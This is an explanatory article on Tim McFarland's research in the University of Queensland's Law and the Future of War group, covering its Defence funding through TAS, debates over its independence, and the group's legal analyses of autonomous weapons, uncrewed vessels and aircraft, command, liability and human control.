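# Tim McFarland's work in the University of Queensland's Law and the Future of War group

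## The fellowship, the research group and its defence funding

Tim McFarland is an engineer turned lawyer who studies how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without a person directing each attack. Around mid-2020 he joined the University of Queensland (UQ) law school in Brisbane as a research fellow, working in a group called Law and the Future of War. Rain Liivoja, a UQ law professor who specialises in military technology, led the group. Australia's Department of Defence funded the group's research on autonomy through a company called the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS).

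### McFarland's route to Queensland

McFarland took a degree in mechanical engineering and held a variety of information technology jobs before completing a law degree and a doctorate on autonomous weapons, according to *Tim McFarland*, an author note on Cambridge University Press's blog, Fifteen Eighty Four. His University of Queensland profile page, *Dr Tim McFarland*, records that he also has a degree in economics, wrote the doctorate at Melbourne Law School and worked for a time in the humanitarian law department of the Australian Red Cross.

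His previous post was as a research fellow at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. His group there, Values in Defence & Security Technology, was part of the School of Engineering and Information Technology, according to *Tim McFarland*, a contributor note on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He had already examined, with Tim McCormack in 2014, whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. From 2016 he published repeatedly with Jai Galliott, who later led the UNSW half of the programme that funded the Queensland group.

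Cambridge University Press published his book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* in 2020. According to Westphal's review of the same title, the book's primary conclusion is that the law "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of such weapons. The book lists McFarland's affiliation as UNSW, so he did most or all of the work on it before the fellowship.

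UQ's profile gives no dates for the fellowship. By September 2020 he was publishing with Liivoja and two other members of the group, which together with the affiliation in the book suggests that he moved around the middle of that year. In December 2025 the University of Queensland still listed him as a research fellow available to supervise students, but the listing is weak evidence that he still held an active post. The programme behind his research had finished eighteen months earlier, the newest of the 22 works under his name dated from 2023, and university profiles often stay online after a job ends.

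### The legal terms

McFarland's field is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, which many writers call the law of armed conflict. In a September 2020 article, Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, including McFarland, adopt the United States Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from a human operator. AWS are not new under that definition. The group's October 2020 explainer, the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, gives the example of close-in weapon systems, which armed forces have used for decades on land and at sea and which, once switched on, detect and fire on incoming threats by themselves.

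Three rules of IHL come up often in the debate. Distinction requires a party to direct its attacks only at combatants, other people taking a direct part in the fighting and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the foreseeable harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The rule on precautions in attack requires planners and commanders, so far as feasible, to verify that a target is lawful, minimise harm to civilians and warn them where they can. Liivoja and colleagues stress that people and States owe these duties, not the weapon. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the United Nations body in Geneva in which States discuss rules for autonomous weapons, has accepted this too.

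In a weapon review, a State checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon before the weapon reaches the field. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires every party to the Protocol to carry out these reviews.

### From the Defence Department to the papers

The money came originally from the Department of Defence's Next Generation Technologies Fund, which was allocated around A$730 million for the years to June 2026, according to OpenGov Asia. Part of the fund went to Defence Cooperative Research Centres, consortia of companies, universities and government scientists that each work on one military technology. DST Group, the department's science and technology arm, expected to spend A$100–150 million on these centres over ten years. It required anyone who joined a centre to do research in line with the centre's publicly stated goals, according to another DST Group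 brochure.

TAS was the first of these centres. Australian Defence Magazine reported four founding participants: the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Australia, the defence technology company DefendTex, RMIT University in Melbourne, and the department. BAE, Thales Australia and Lockheed Martin were to lead the first three projects, on land, sea and air systems. UQ was then listed only as a potential partner.

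*Grant Award View* (Department of Defence, 2020) lists the award to TAS as A$55 million including tax, for a term from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. The department originally entered A$50 million and corrected the amount in May 2020. The difference equals Australia's ten per cent goods and services tax, which probably explains why press reports and TAS itself give the figure as A$50 million.

The money passed from TAS to the Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems (the ethics and law programme), which UQ and UNSW Canberra ran together. The University of Queensland's *Man meets machine in Australian-first* (2019) announced the programme on 1 March 2019 as a A$9 million, five-year study led jointly by Liivoja and Galliott, and called it the biggest investment anywhere in understanding the social dimension of military robotics. The University of Queensland's *Programme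 on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* gives slightly wider dates, January 2019 to June 2024, so the programme ended in the same month as the grant to TAS. If the whole A$9 million came out of that grant, the programme took a little under a fifth of it. The announcement did not divide the sum between the two universities.

In *Minimum levels of human intervention*, a policy brief on his 2022 paper of the same name, McFarland acknowledges funding from the Next Generation Technologies Fund through TAS. The acknowledgement concerns the research and does not establish who paid his salary. Eve Massingham, another research fellow in the group, disclosed in her Lowy Institute author note, *Eve Massingham*, that the group as a whole received government money through TAS.

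TAS was a partner of the group as well as a funder. The University of Queensland's web page *Law and the Future of War* lists three partners: TAS, UNSW Canberra and the Program on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies, for which McFarland had written a briefing paper on defining AWS in 2018. According to the university's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, the group regularly dealt with the Department of Defence, the Attorney-General's Department and the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, where Liivoja had been a visiting legal fellow. In the same article, Liivoja said that TAS supported industry in developing "useful gadgets" for Defence, including weapon systems that work without a person pulling the trigger in real time, and that the lawyers helped to ensure that such systems met legal and ethical standards.

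### After June 2024

It is hard to establish what happened to TAS after the grant ran out. According to DST Group, Defence had the option to extend a centre once, by up to three years. Towards the end of the term, TAS chief executive Glen Schafer told Defence Connect that the company had delivered 23 projects. He described its code of practice and responsible-AI toolkit as part of a legacy, and hoped that TAS could "continue to play a role". He sounded as if the company was preparing for its main funding to end, but he did not announce that it would close.

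The group is easier to trace, because its members went on publishing under another name, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. In July 2024 the institute took over from UQ's law school as publisher of the group's podcast, *Law and the Future of War*. Lauren Sanders, who had worked in the group and co-produces the podcast, is a director of the institute, as the ANU National Security College's *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders* confirms. Liivoja is also a director. In November 2024 both took part in the institute's webinar on weapon reviews, along with Damian Copeland and Natalia Jevglevskaja, two more of the group's authors. UQ published the reports of the 2023 and 2024 expert meetings on weapon reviews, held in Sydney, and the institute published the report of the next one, held in Geneva in March 2025.

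Nobody seems to have formally dissolved the group. Its page was still online in August 2026, and HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert*, a biography from mid-2025, described Liivoja as the group's leader. His current University of Queensland profile, *Professor Rain Liivoja*, mentions the institute but not the group, and lists the ethics and law programme under past funding.

### How independent was the research?

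Liivoja's group wrote about the legality of weapons, and its funding came from a department that might buy them. The most persistent critics of such arrangements also have a stake in the argument. They write for SafeGround, an Australian organisation that belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

Stanley (2025), in *Degrees of Defence*, surveys the ties between Australian universities and the defence sector, and mainly criticises their secrecy. Australia has no central public database of research funded by the defence industry, and Stanley finds the money almost impossible to trace through the hubs and partnerships that distribute it. Stanley also argues that defence funding creates powerful incentives and shapes research priorities, and lists the Next Generation Technologies Fund and TAS among the main channels. Stanley's proposals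 include ethics panels with legal and public members, and an assessment of humanitarian impact before a university approves a project.

Stanley does not discuss the UQ law group, and the charge of secrecy does not apply well to it. A government register lists the grant to TAS, UQ announced the programme and its cost, and McFarland named his funder. The agreement between TAS and the two universities would be a better test of independence, because it would show whether TAS had any say over topics or drafts. None of these public documents includes it.

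In an earlier SafeGround report, *Australia Out of the Loop*, Caldwell (2020) calls the programme the "most worrying initiative" at TAS, an attempt to write ethics and law into the programming of autonomous weapons. The Australian government was resisting a ban as premature, and Caldwell thinks the research helped it to do so, because the government has a reason to keep the option open as long as somebody is working on an ethical autonomous weapon. Caldwell would object even if the research succeeded, on the grounds that it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine, however well it decides.

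Caldwell's description of the project matches the universities' own. The University of Queensland had announced a study that "aims to embed ethics and the law into autonomous defence systems", and UNSW advertised a programme to do the same in the design of future autonomous weapons. But the Queensland half's publications, in the university's *Research Papers*, are mostly articles on legal doctrine, such as when an uncrewed vessel counts as a ship and who is liable when an autonomous system does damage.

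One item on the list does bring the group very close to its funder. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) present the making of Athena AI, an image-recognition and decision-support system, as a case study in building ethics into defence technology. Four of the six authors worked for TAS and one for the firm that makes the system; the sixth was Liivoja. Athena AI came out of a TAS project and later won military orders, according to Defence Connect. The authors list their affiliations at the top of the article, but they are assessing their own work, and the article should be read with that in mind. McFarland had no part in the article.

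Some members had outside interests related to their research. Copeland, a part-time senior research fellow who wrote on weapon reviews, was also a serving member of the Australian Defence Force and a director of a law practice that specialises in such reviews, according to the notes to an episode of Law and the Future of War.

In *The circulation of power and ethics in AI, robotics, and autonomy research in Australia* (Circus Bazaar), Sian Troath, who researches Australian defence policy, makes a criticism that is less direct but harder to answer. Troath argues that Defence treats ethics as a problem to solve on the way to military advantage. A force cannot use a system that its soldiers and the public distrust, so it pays for research that may make the system trustworthy. Troath's examples include the A$9 million programme. On this account, no one needs to pressure a researcher, because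 the funder has already influenced the research by choosing which questions to fund. Troath, who has also worked under a Defence contract, does not call the research inherently suspect, and quotes Meredith Whittaker's point, made about industry funding, that such dependence does not mean the researchers are compromised.

The group's usual safeguards partly address these criticisms. Its policy briefs and blog articles carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Australian government. Readers can learn from this where the money came from, but not whether an author wrote freely. Peer review is a stronger safeguard. McFarland's papers from the fellowship appeared in outside journals, including the *Journal of Conflict & Security Law* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, whose referees had no stake in TAS. But peer review doesn't resolve Troath's complaint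 about which arguments get written, because referees test only whether an argument holds.

Liivoja and colleagues expressly take no position on whether States should ban AWS, the most contested question. They set out what the law requires in the absence of a ban, and add that some AWS may be so hard to predict that nobody could ever use them lawfully. The group's tone was sometimes less neutral. In its explainer of October 2020, the group calls "killer robots" an emotive and sensationalist term, apparently chosen to support a preferred regulatory outcome, and dismisses fears of such machines running amok as unrealistic given the state of the art. Liivoja had said at the programme's launch that autonomous systems might in some high-risk circumstances be more reliable than human decision-makers and so save lives. But Jevglevskaja and Liivoja also published a chapter in 2021 whose subtitle refers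 to humanitarian arguments in defence of international arms control, which suggests that the group had no brief to oppose regulation.

The group's interests also overlap with the government's case against a ban. Caldwell reports that Australia answered calls for a ban by saying that existing law suffices and that it reviews every new weapon, and weapon reviews became one of the group's main subjects. A critic can read that as research serving policy. It may equally be what one would expect of IHL specialists in a country that takes Article 36 seriously, and none of Caldwell, Stanley and Troath gives an example of TAS or the department changing a finding.

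The suspicion is weaker in McFarland's case because he had already concluded that IHL does not bar autonomous weapons in a book that largely predates his Queensland post, so the fellowship cannot have been the source of that view. Admittedly, his earlier employer was a university campus at a military academy, and a programme with defence money may well prefer to hire people who do not start from the view that its subject is unlawful. That would be the kind of selection that worries Troath, but it would not affect the merits of McFarland's legal arguments.

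## The group's publications on military autonomy

The group came closest to a joint position in *Are autonomous weapons systems prohibited?*, a short article that McFarland wrote with Liivoja, Massingham and Simon McKenzie. TAS published it on its blog, Game-Changer, on 9 September 2020. According to the acknowledgements in SIPRI (2021), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, McFarland's three co-authors had taken part in an online series of expert discussions on AWS and IHL in June 2020.

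### Does existing law ban autonomous weapons?

Liivoja and colleagues start from the fact that no rule outlaws AWS as a class. The ban on anti-personnel landmines and the limits on booby-traps might cover some devices that meet the definition, but not the rest.

A weapon can still be inherently unlawful under three general prohibitions. These cover weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that by nature strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and weapons that would foreseeably do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Lawyers apply these prohibitions to the weapon's normal intended use. A State therefore can't justify an indiscriminate weapon by citing an improbable setting in which it would harm no civilians, and a freak accident doesn't make a weapon unlawful if it normally works. Some AWS might breach one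 of these prohibitions, but autonomy alone does not, so Liivoja and colleagues conclude that AWS are not all inherently unlawful.

### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, is another possible source of a general ban. It provides that people in war remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Liivoja and colleagues acknowledge considerable disagreement about its meaning, but they think it has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, because the Additional Protocols of that year wrote the general rules on weapons into treaty law.

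Others give the Martens Clause a much larger role. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, argues that machines cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity, and that widespread public opposition to such weapons is evidence of what public conscience dictates. Two legal points support this view. Additional Protocol I repeats the clause in its first article, which would be odd if its drafters thought they had made it redundant. And in 1996, nearly twenty years after the Protocol, the International Court of Justice described the clause as an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, though it did not use the clause to declare nuclear weapons unlawful.

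The argument from 1977 looks like the weakest step in the article. The codified rules deal with suffering, indiscriminate effects and environmental damage. Many opponents of AWS object instead to the loss of human judgement over killing, and it is hard to see how the Protocols settled that. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against AWS even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, defends a ban using legal principles that rest on fundamental moral ones and are not open to reinterpretation. Still, a strong moral objection is far from a binding prohibition. Courts and governments have mostly been unwilling to let the Martens Clause outlaw a weapon by itself, and Liivoja and colleagues are probably right on that practical point.

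### One weapon in three places

If no general ban applies, the legality of an attack depends on the people who carry it out. They must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Unlike a soldier with a bayonet, who can see whom the blade will hit, the user of a complex weapon has to rely on an expectation about what it will do. Liivoja and colleagues therefore place great weight on how confident that user can reasonably be.

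They illustrate this with a land-based AWS that identifies and attacks armed vehicles but cannot clearly identify people. The State has tested the system and approved it in a weapon review, and the commander understands what it can do.

Liivoja and colleagues see no legal problem with a commander using a system that cannot recognise civilians if troops have secured and patrol the zone and there are no civilians inside for it to hit. They think the system would be operationally valuable there.

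If the system were moved to farmland with a heavy military presence, where farmers routinely carry guns against predatory animals, a gun in a vehicle would no longer show that the driver is a fighter. Liivoja and colleagues think the commander could still use the system with settings and parameters that suit the area, though they do not specify any. Restricting it to vehicles with mounted heavy weapons might work, for instance, if its sensors could reliably tell a machine gun on a truck from a rifle on the back seat.

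The last setting is a dense city with high rates of crime and civil unrest. Here they find a significant risk to civilians and call the use "legally problematic", but do not call it unlawful in every case.

The system is the same throughout, but the harm the commander can foresee differs, and the rules on attacks apply to that harm. A successful weapon review therefore cannot settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Liivoja and colleagues make a similar comparison with sea mines, which can be highly automated and still comply with IHL because of where navies use them. A similar weapon with the same automation would be more likely to lead to violations on land.

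### How much confidence is enough?

Liivoja and colleagues give no figure and say that IHL has never prescribed one. They suggest borrowing the "reasonable military commander" standard, which lawyers developed for judging whether civilian harm was disproportionate. In their example, a commander fires a tried and tested artillery round at a verified military target well away from civilians, but the round misfires and kills some. The commander is not responsible, because it was reasonable to expect the round to work. They also cite the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which accepted that there would be "room for argument in close cases", and the United Kingdom's position that a court should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

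This is a sensible account of the law, but it gives a commander limited help with a new system. Armies have fired artillery for centuries, so officers broadly agree on what to expect from it. Nobody has comparable experience of an AWS that has just entered service, and a reasonable commander may have to rely mainly on test results from the manufacturer and the State. If those tests took place in a desert, they may not show how the system will behave in a town. The standard could even give States a reason to test less, since commanders would then have less information for a court to hold against them.

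Liivoja and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring comprehensive testing and users who know enough to tell when the system will perform lawfully. They cite Aegis, a combat system on warships, as proof that such confidence is possible. But Aegis operates in surroundings where its users already have good evidence of how it behaves, so it shows only that some AWS can meet these requirements. How many errors a commander may accept in the armed farmland remains a matter of judgement.

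The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) still treated the choice of legal standards for autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as unresolved, after a United Nations panel had reported the use of an autonomous armed drone against retreating forces in Libya. SIPRI (2023) found no dispute that AWS must comply with international humanitarian law, but continuing uncertainty about how to interpret and apply some of its rules.

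### Ships without crews

According to the University of Queensland's publication list, McKenzie, Massingham, Liivoja and Brendan Walker-Munro wrote most of the group's papers on ships, aircraft, command and liability. McFarland wrote none of them. Many of these papers concern vehicles, armed or unarmed, because armed forces want autonomy for surveillance and transport as well as for attacks.

In *When Is a Ship a Ship?*, McKenzie (2020) examines whether uncrewed craft fit the categories of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention gives rights of navigation to "ships" and "vessels" without defining either word. If an uncrewed craft is neither, a navy may lack a firm legal basis for sending it through a strait near another country's coast, and may be unable to claim immunity for it as State property. McKenzie concludes in the working-paper version that the better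 reading of "ship" includes both remotely controlled and autonomous craft, but that it will be harder for them to qualify as warships.

Only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as using force against other vessels or joining a blockade. Article 29 of the Convention requires a warship to be commanded by a commissioned officer and "manned" by a crew under military discipline. On a plain reading, that rules out a vessel with nobody aboard.

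McKenzie proposed a solution to this problem in 2024, in The Conversation's *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons but no crew*, after the Australian government announced plans for six "optionally crewed" vessels. The definition of a warship goes back to the nineteenth century, when States wanted to distinguish their warships from privateers, the private ships that fought for profit. It was meant to keep violence at sea under State control, so McKenzie argues that it should not be read as reserving rights for vessels with people on board. This argument is persuasive for a boat that a naval crew steers from shore, but less so for one that navigates and chooses targets by itself, because the State's control over that boat is in doubt.

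Practice has moved faster than the treaty. *From technology to law* cites reports that Ukrainian sea drones sank three Russian naval vessels in 2024. According to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, the United States Navy's 2022 handbook describes uncrewed systems as able to "operate independently as a ship". Yet the Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that Australian and Philippine lawyers at a workshop in Manila in September 2024 were still discussing whether a warship's officer has to be aboard. McKenzie thinks the Convention's 169 parties are unlikely to agree on an amendment, and urges governments to state their views publicly so that customary law can develop.

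Other rules are just as hard to apply to uncrewed vehicles. In *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles* (2020), McKenzie cites a safety convention that requires ships in heavy traffic to allow immediate human control of the steering. It is unclear whether a remote link would be enough. Some maritime safety rules do not strictly bind navies, but many States follow them as a matter of policy.

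### Aircraft that have to communicate

Military aircraft are exempt from most international civil aviation rules. Massingham (2020), in *Autonomous Military Aircraft and the Importance of Communication*, argues that they must still comply with key rules that keep civil aviation safe, and identifies what an autonomous aircraft must be able to communicate to share airspace lawfully in peace and in war. The group's explainer *Uncrewed military platforms* adds that a military aircraft must be able to obey a summons to land, so designers have to allow for this.

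Massingham (2021), in *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list*, found that Australia's own defence aviation rules then excluded autonomous aircraft from deployment, because a qualified remote pilot had to be able to intervene at every stage of a flight. The regulator updated those rules every six months, so a government could easily remove the requirement. Germany cancelled Euro Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft project that had cost nearly US$800 million, partly because the aircraft lacked collision-avoidance equipment and could not get clearance to fly in European airspace.

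These findings cover what a force must arrange before it can fly, and they would apply even if the aircraft carried no weapons. The international duties remain unsettled. Maluf-Mas (2025) cites Massingham's work on the need to further clarify what the law requires of State aircraft.

### When is a machine under command?

Military aircraft, like warships, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020), in *Command in the Age of Autonomy*, pointed out that several militaries had stretched this requirement without explaining why. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark counted preprogrammed or automated craft as military aircraft, with no apparent limit on how autonomous the craft could be. An influential expert manual on air warfare did much the same.

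The three see little difficulty in treating a remotely operated craft as under command. A preprogrammed craft is arguably under command too, because military personnel wrote the instructions that limit its behaviour. They are much less sure about a system that learns from its surroundings, and ask whether supervision of the learning by a member of the armed forces would be enough. If a craft were so autonomous that nobody in the armed forces commanded it, it would cease to be a warship or military aircraft and so would lose the right to fight.

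Two years later, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie returned to the problem in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*. Applying the standard method for interpreting treaties, they find that militaries understand "under the command" in various ways, and that neither the phrase's context nor the treaties' purpose settles its meaning. They therefore turn to the drafting history and to what States have done since. From that evidence, they conclude that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, as long as the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

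This leaves considerable room for autonomy, and it resembles how commanders already treat human subordinates, who receive an objective and work out the details. The comparison is imperfect because a sailor who ignores orders is still under command and can be punished, whereas a malfunctioning vessel has only departed from the commander's intent. It would be strange if every serious fault meant that a vessel was no longer a warship. To avoid that result, one would probably have to ask whether the commander had good reason to expect the system to fulfil the intent, which returns to the problem of confidence from the 2020 joint article.

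### Orders, negligence and defective machines

Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, commanders can be held criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* argues that the doctrine does not cover control over a weapon, because it presupposes a relationship between individuals. Massingham and McKenzie, in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, look to test records for accountability instead. International criminal law sets a high threshold for convicting an individual, and clear documentation of what a weapon could do and how reliably would help show what an accused commander knew.

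*Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (Walker-Munro, 2023) examines the responsibility of service members who receive orders. It uses an Australian War College scenario in which an air force pilot relies on sensor data and AI assessments that lead to an unlawful order to attack. Australian law protects a service member who obeys an unlawful order only if the member did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful. In a policy brief on the article, Walker-Munro concludes that personnel still have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, but will have to learn how these systems reach their recommendations and check those recommendations against other sources, such as aerial or ground surveillance.

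That may be asking a lot of a pilot with seconds to decide. A persuasive but mistaken assessment could also make an order's illegality harder to spot, and so strengthen the pilot's defence. Walker-Munro insists that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance. This is a useful caution for the 2020 joint article, where confidence depends heavily on testing and experience, because a good record is reassuring only if the next operation resembles the earlier ones.

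Most accidents will not be war crimes, and Walker-Munro looks to civil law to deal with them. *Do androids dream of a duty of care?* argues that Australian troops owe a duty of care at home and overseas whenever they are not actually attacking the enemy, which would open the way to negligence claims. *Exploring manufacturer strict liability as regulation for autonomous military systems* examines American and British liability regimes and proposes strict liability for manufacturers as the most appropriate scheme available in Australia. Under strict liability a claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, so an injured civilian would not have to reconstruct how the software went wrong. It would not establish whether the commander should have used the system at all.

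## McFarland on human control of autonomous weapons

McFarland's papers on human control start from the idea that autonomy is a way of exercising control, whereas most people think of an autonomous weapon as one that is to some degree outside human control. He explains this most fully in "The Concept of Autonomy", his chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). The book is about cyber operations, but he thinks much of the discussion applies equally to robots. He adapted parts of the chapter from a 2015 article and refers readers to his 2020 book for more detail, so he had the idea before he came to Queensland.

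### Control in advance

McFarland describes an autonomous system as one that senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal people have given it. He accepts that this makes a thermostat autonomous in a small way. He rejects the common practice of sorting machines into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" ones. He thinks autonomy is a matter of degree and can differ between the functions of a single system. For instance, a cyber weapon might search for targets alone but wait for a person's approval before attacking. People tend to call a system autonomous once they can't foresee every step it will take.

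McFarland calls this control because computers only carry out instructions. He imagines a cyber weapon that damages any system matching a stored description and otherwise keeps searching. The developers chose its targets when they wrote the description, even though the weapon appears to choose them itself. His real example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Its makers could not rely on an internet connection inside the plant, so they put all the worm's logic into its code. Security researchers at Symantec thought this might have taken five to ten core developers six months, and that the developers would have needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment for testing. McFarland concludes that humans control autonomous software, and that they apply this control "in advance rather than in real time".

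The argument is less convincing for software that learns, because it may act on rules that no person wrote and that its operator does not know. McFarland replies that the developers intended the learning process, so the rules it produces still express the operator's intent. But someone can intend a process without foreseeing its results, and IHL's rules on attacks depend heavily on what a commander can foresee.

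Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist who wrote the next chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, objects that McFarland's description fits most non-trivial automated systems. Almost all of them contain bugs, and nobody can predict all the data they will receive, so their exact behaviour is never certain. McFarland can accept this, since he denies that there is a sharp boundary. But then a government cannot use his definition to decide which weapons to regulate. He says only that regulators are interested in the higher degrees of autonomy.

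In its position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) stresses that an autonomous weapon, once activated, strikes in response to its surroundings and a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC calls this a loss of human control and wants new binding rules. McFarland would accept these facts but say that whoever wrote the target profile exercised control, whereas the ICRC is asking for control over the particular strike.

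### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Many opponents of AWS argue that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. McFarland and Jai Galliott challenged this argument in a 2021 chapter subtitled "Problematizing the Meaningful Human Control Argument Against Killer Robots". Oxford University Press lists the chapter in the part of the book called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", alongside a moral defence of such weapons. Galliott co-edited the book.

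McFarland's objection follows from his account of autonomy. If software carries out decisions that people made earlier, more autonomy does not always mean less human control. The useful questions are what kind of control people have and whether it is enough for the task, and calling control "meaningful" does not settle either one. Some who use the phrase "meaningful human control" want a person to supervise every attack as it happens, which would rule out most AWS. Others would be satisfied with limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, which navies have accepted for decades.

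Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the vagueness of "meaningful human control". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they see a "constructive ambiguity" that may help to bridge the gap between governments' positions. They also like the phrase because it moves the debate away from the boundary between automation and autonomy, and towards the kinds and levels of control that people ought to have over weapons. McFarland gave up on that boundary too, so his position is closer to theirs than the papers' titles suggest. Ambiguity probably does help diplomats to begin talking, but an officer deciding whether to launch a weapon needs something more definite, which McFarland tried to provide the following year.

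### How much intervention does IHL require?

McFarland begins his 2022 journal article, *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, and its policy brief by separating two aspects of control. Direct control is what an operator does with a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. Armed forces also control violence much more broadly, by reviewing weapons, training personnel, setting objectives and rules of engagement, and vetting targets. Autonomy mainly displaces direct control, and McFarland uses "human intervention" to mean only direct control.

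He finds no rule that fixes how much human intervention an attack needs. No IHL treaty or customary rule refers to AWS, and IHL contains very little on how people should control any weapon. Lawyers therefore have to infer the limits from general rules, whose drafters assumed that people would perform the tasks that software may now take over.

Since IHL places its duties on people, McFarland infers that those who plan, decide upon or conduct an attack must keep the practical ability to meet those duties when they use an AWS. He says this ability depends on having enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its interaction with targets and surroundings, and enough power to affect what the weapon does as circumstances change.

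In the 2020 joint article, Liivoja and colleagues required users to be reasonably confident about an AWS before deploying it. McFarland also asks what users can find out and change after deployment.

McFarland does not conclude that someone must be able to intervene at every moment. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but States have long tolerated weapons that nobody can call back. Operators cannot steer every missile in flight, and armed forces leave mines in place for long periods without direct supervision. An autonomous weapon system may make intervention harder without making an unlawful result more likely.

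McFarland therefore treats the requirement as a matter of managing risk. The main duty of a person responsible for a manual weapon is to operate it properly. In an AWS, the control system does part of the operator's job, and the responsible person has to watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably increase the risk of a violation. McFarland identifies three sources of risk specific to AWS: the behaviour of complex control software, the tendency of automated systems to fail in conditions their developers did not prepare them for, and "runaway failure", in which a system goes wrong and no person can step in.

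### An illustration: the lost radio link

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to search a stretch of road for enemy tanks for two hours. There are no civilians on the road at launch. After half an hour, jamming cuts the radio link, and then a column of refugees on tractors and trucks enters the area. (This example is hypothetical and does not come from McFarland.)

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In this case, nothing becomes apparent to the operator, who cannot see the refugees or call off the drone, so both of McFarland's foundations are missing.

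Whether the army has broken the law then depends on what it did before launch. If it expected jamming, it could have programmed the drone to stop attacking and fly home when the link failed. Its people would have given up direct control for part of the flight but kept the risk to the refugees low, and on McFarland's approach the mission could well be lawful. If the army let the drone keep seeking and attacking targets, all three of his risks would matter. The software might mistake a tractor for a tank, perhaps because nobody had tested it on a road full of refugees. The drone might then repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition, whereas a missile that nobody can recall usually makes only one mistake, within minutes.

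A rule that an operator must always be able to intervene would forbid both missions if the army expected to lose the link. It would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop armed forces from using autonomy where jamming makes it most useful. McFarland's approach distinguishes between the missions, so it seems closer to existing law. However, he doesn't specify what level of risk is "unacceptably" high, so two honest lawyers could agree on every fact about the second drone and still disagree about whether the army could send it.

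Risk management also suits some IHL rules better than others. The rules on precautions and proportionality already involve judgements of degree, whereas the rule of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians, however few. McFarland asks only whether people can meet their legal duties, so his approach does not address Shany's objection that even law-abiding AWS could be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos underlying IHL.

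### Where trust comes in

An operator who cannot watch or correct a weapon has to trust it. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* (2023), McFarland observed that engineers and lawyers approached this relationship differently. Developers wanted systems that deserved trust, and trust implies some uncertainty about what a system will do, while governments in the GGE talked about control and hardly mentioned trust.

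McFarland borrows a definition of trust from the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues. They describe a kind of contract, in which a person relies on an AI system to behave in a stated way in stated circumstances. For example, a person might rely on the system to classify a potential target correctly as military or civilian and to explain its reasoning clearly. Trust is warranted if the system can behave as the contract states. The aim is to match the user's trust to the system's actual ability, so more trust is not always better.

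McFarland examines the relation between trust and control using research on how organisations govern people, but warns that this research should be applied to weapons with caution. Some of it treats trust and control as substitutes, because a manager who trusts an employee needs fewer formal controls. Other work treats them as complements that can strengthen each other. Both patterns are plausible for weapons. A crew that trusts a defensive gun may supervise it less, but a reliable off-switch may also make the crew more willing to trust it.

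McFarland proposes that the law set limits on what a system may do, without intruding unduly into how its designers and users meet them. Designers should make sure that operators never need to trust the system beyond those limits. For this to work, lawmakers would have to write limits in terms that fit a contract with a machine. Engineers can test a limit such as "stop attacking within five seconds of losing the link", but they can't test "take constant care to spare civilians" until somebody translates it into particular behaviour. McFarland expects such changes to affect weapon reviews and the rules on accountability.

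The division between trust and control is less clear if software keeps the drone inside its permitted area, because the operator is then trusting software to enforce the legal limit as well as to act within it. McFarland also starts from the premise that new rules should not interfere more than necessary, because existing law seems to leave room for both trust and control. This is a policy preference that a government would have no reason to share if it wanted a person to approve every attack.

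### Optimisation without numbers

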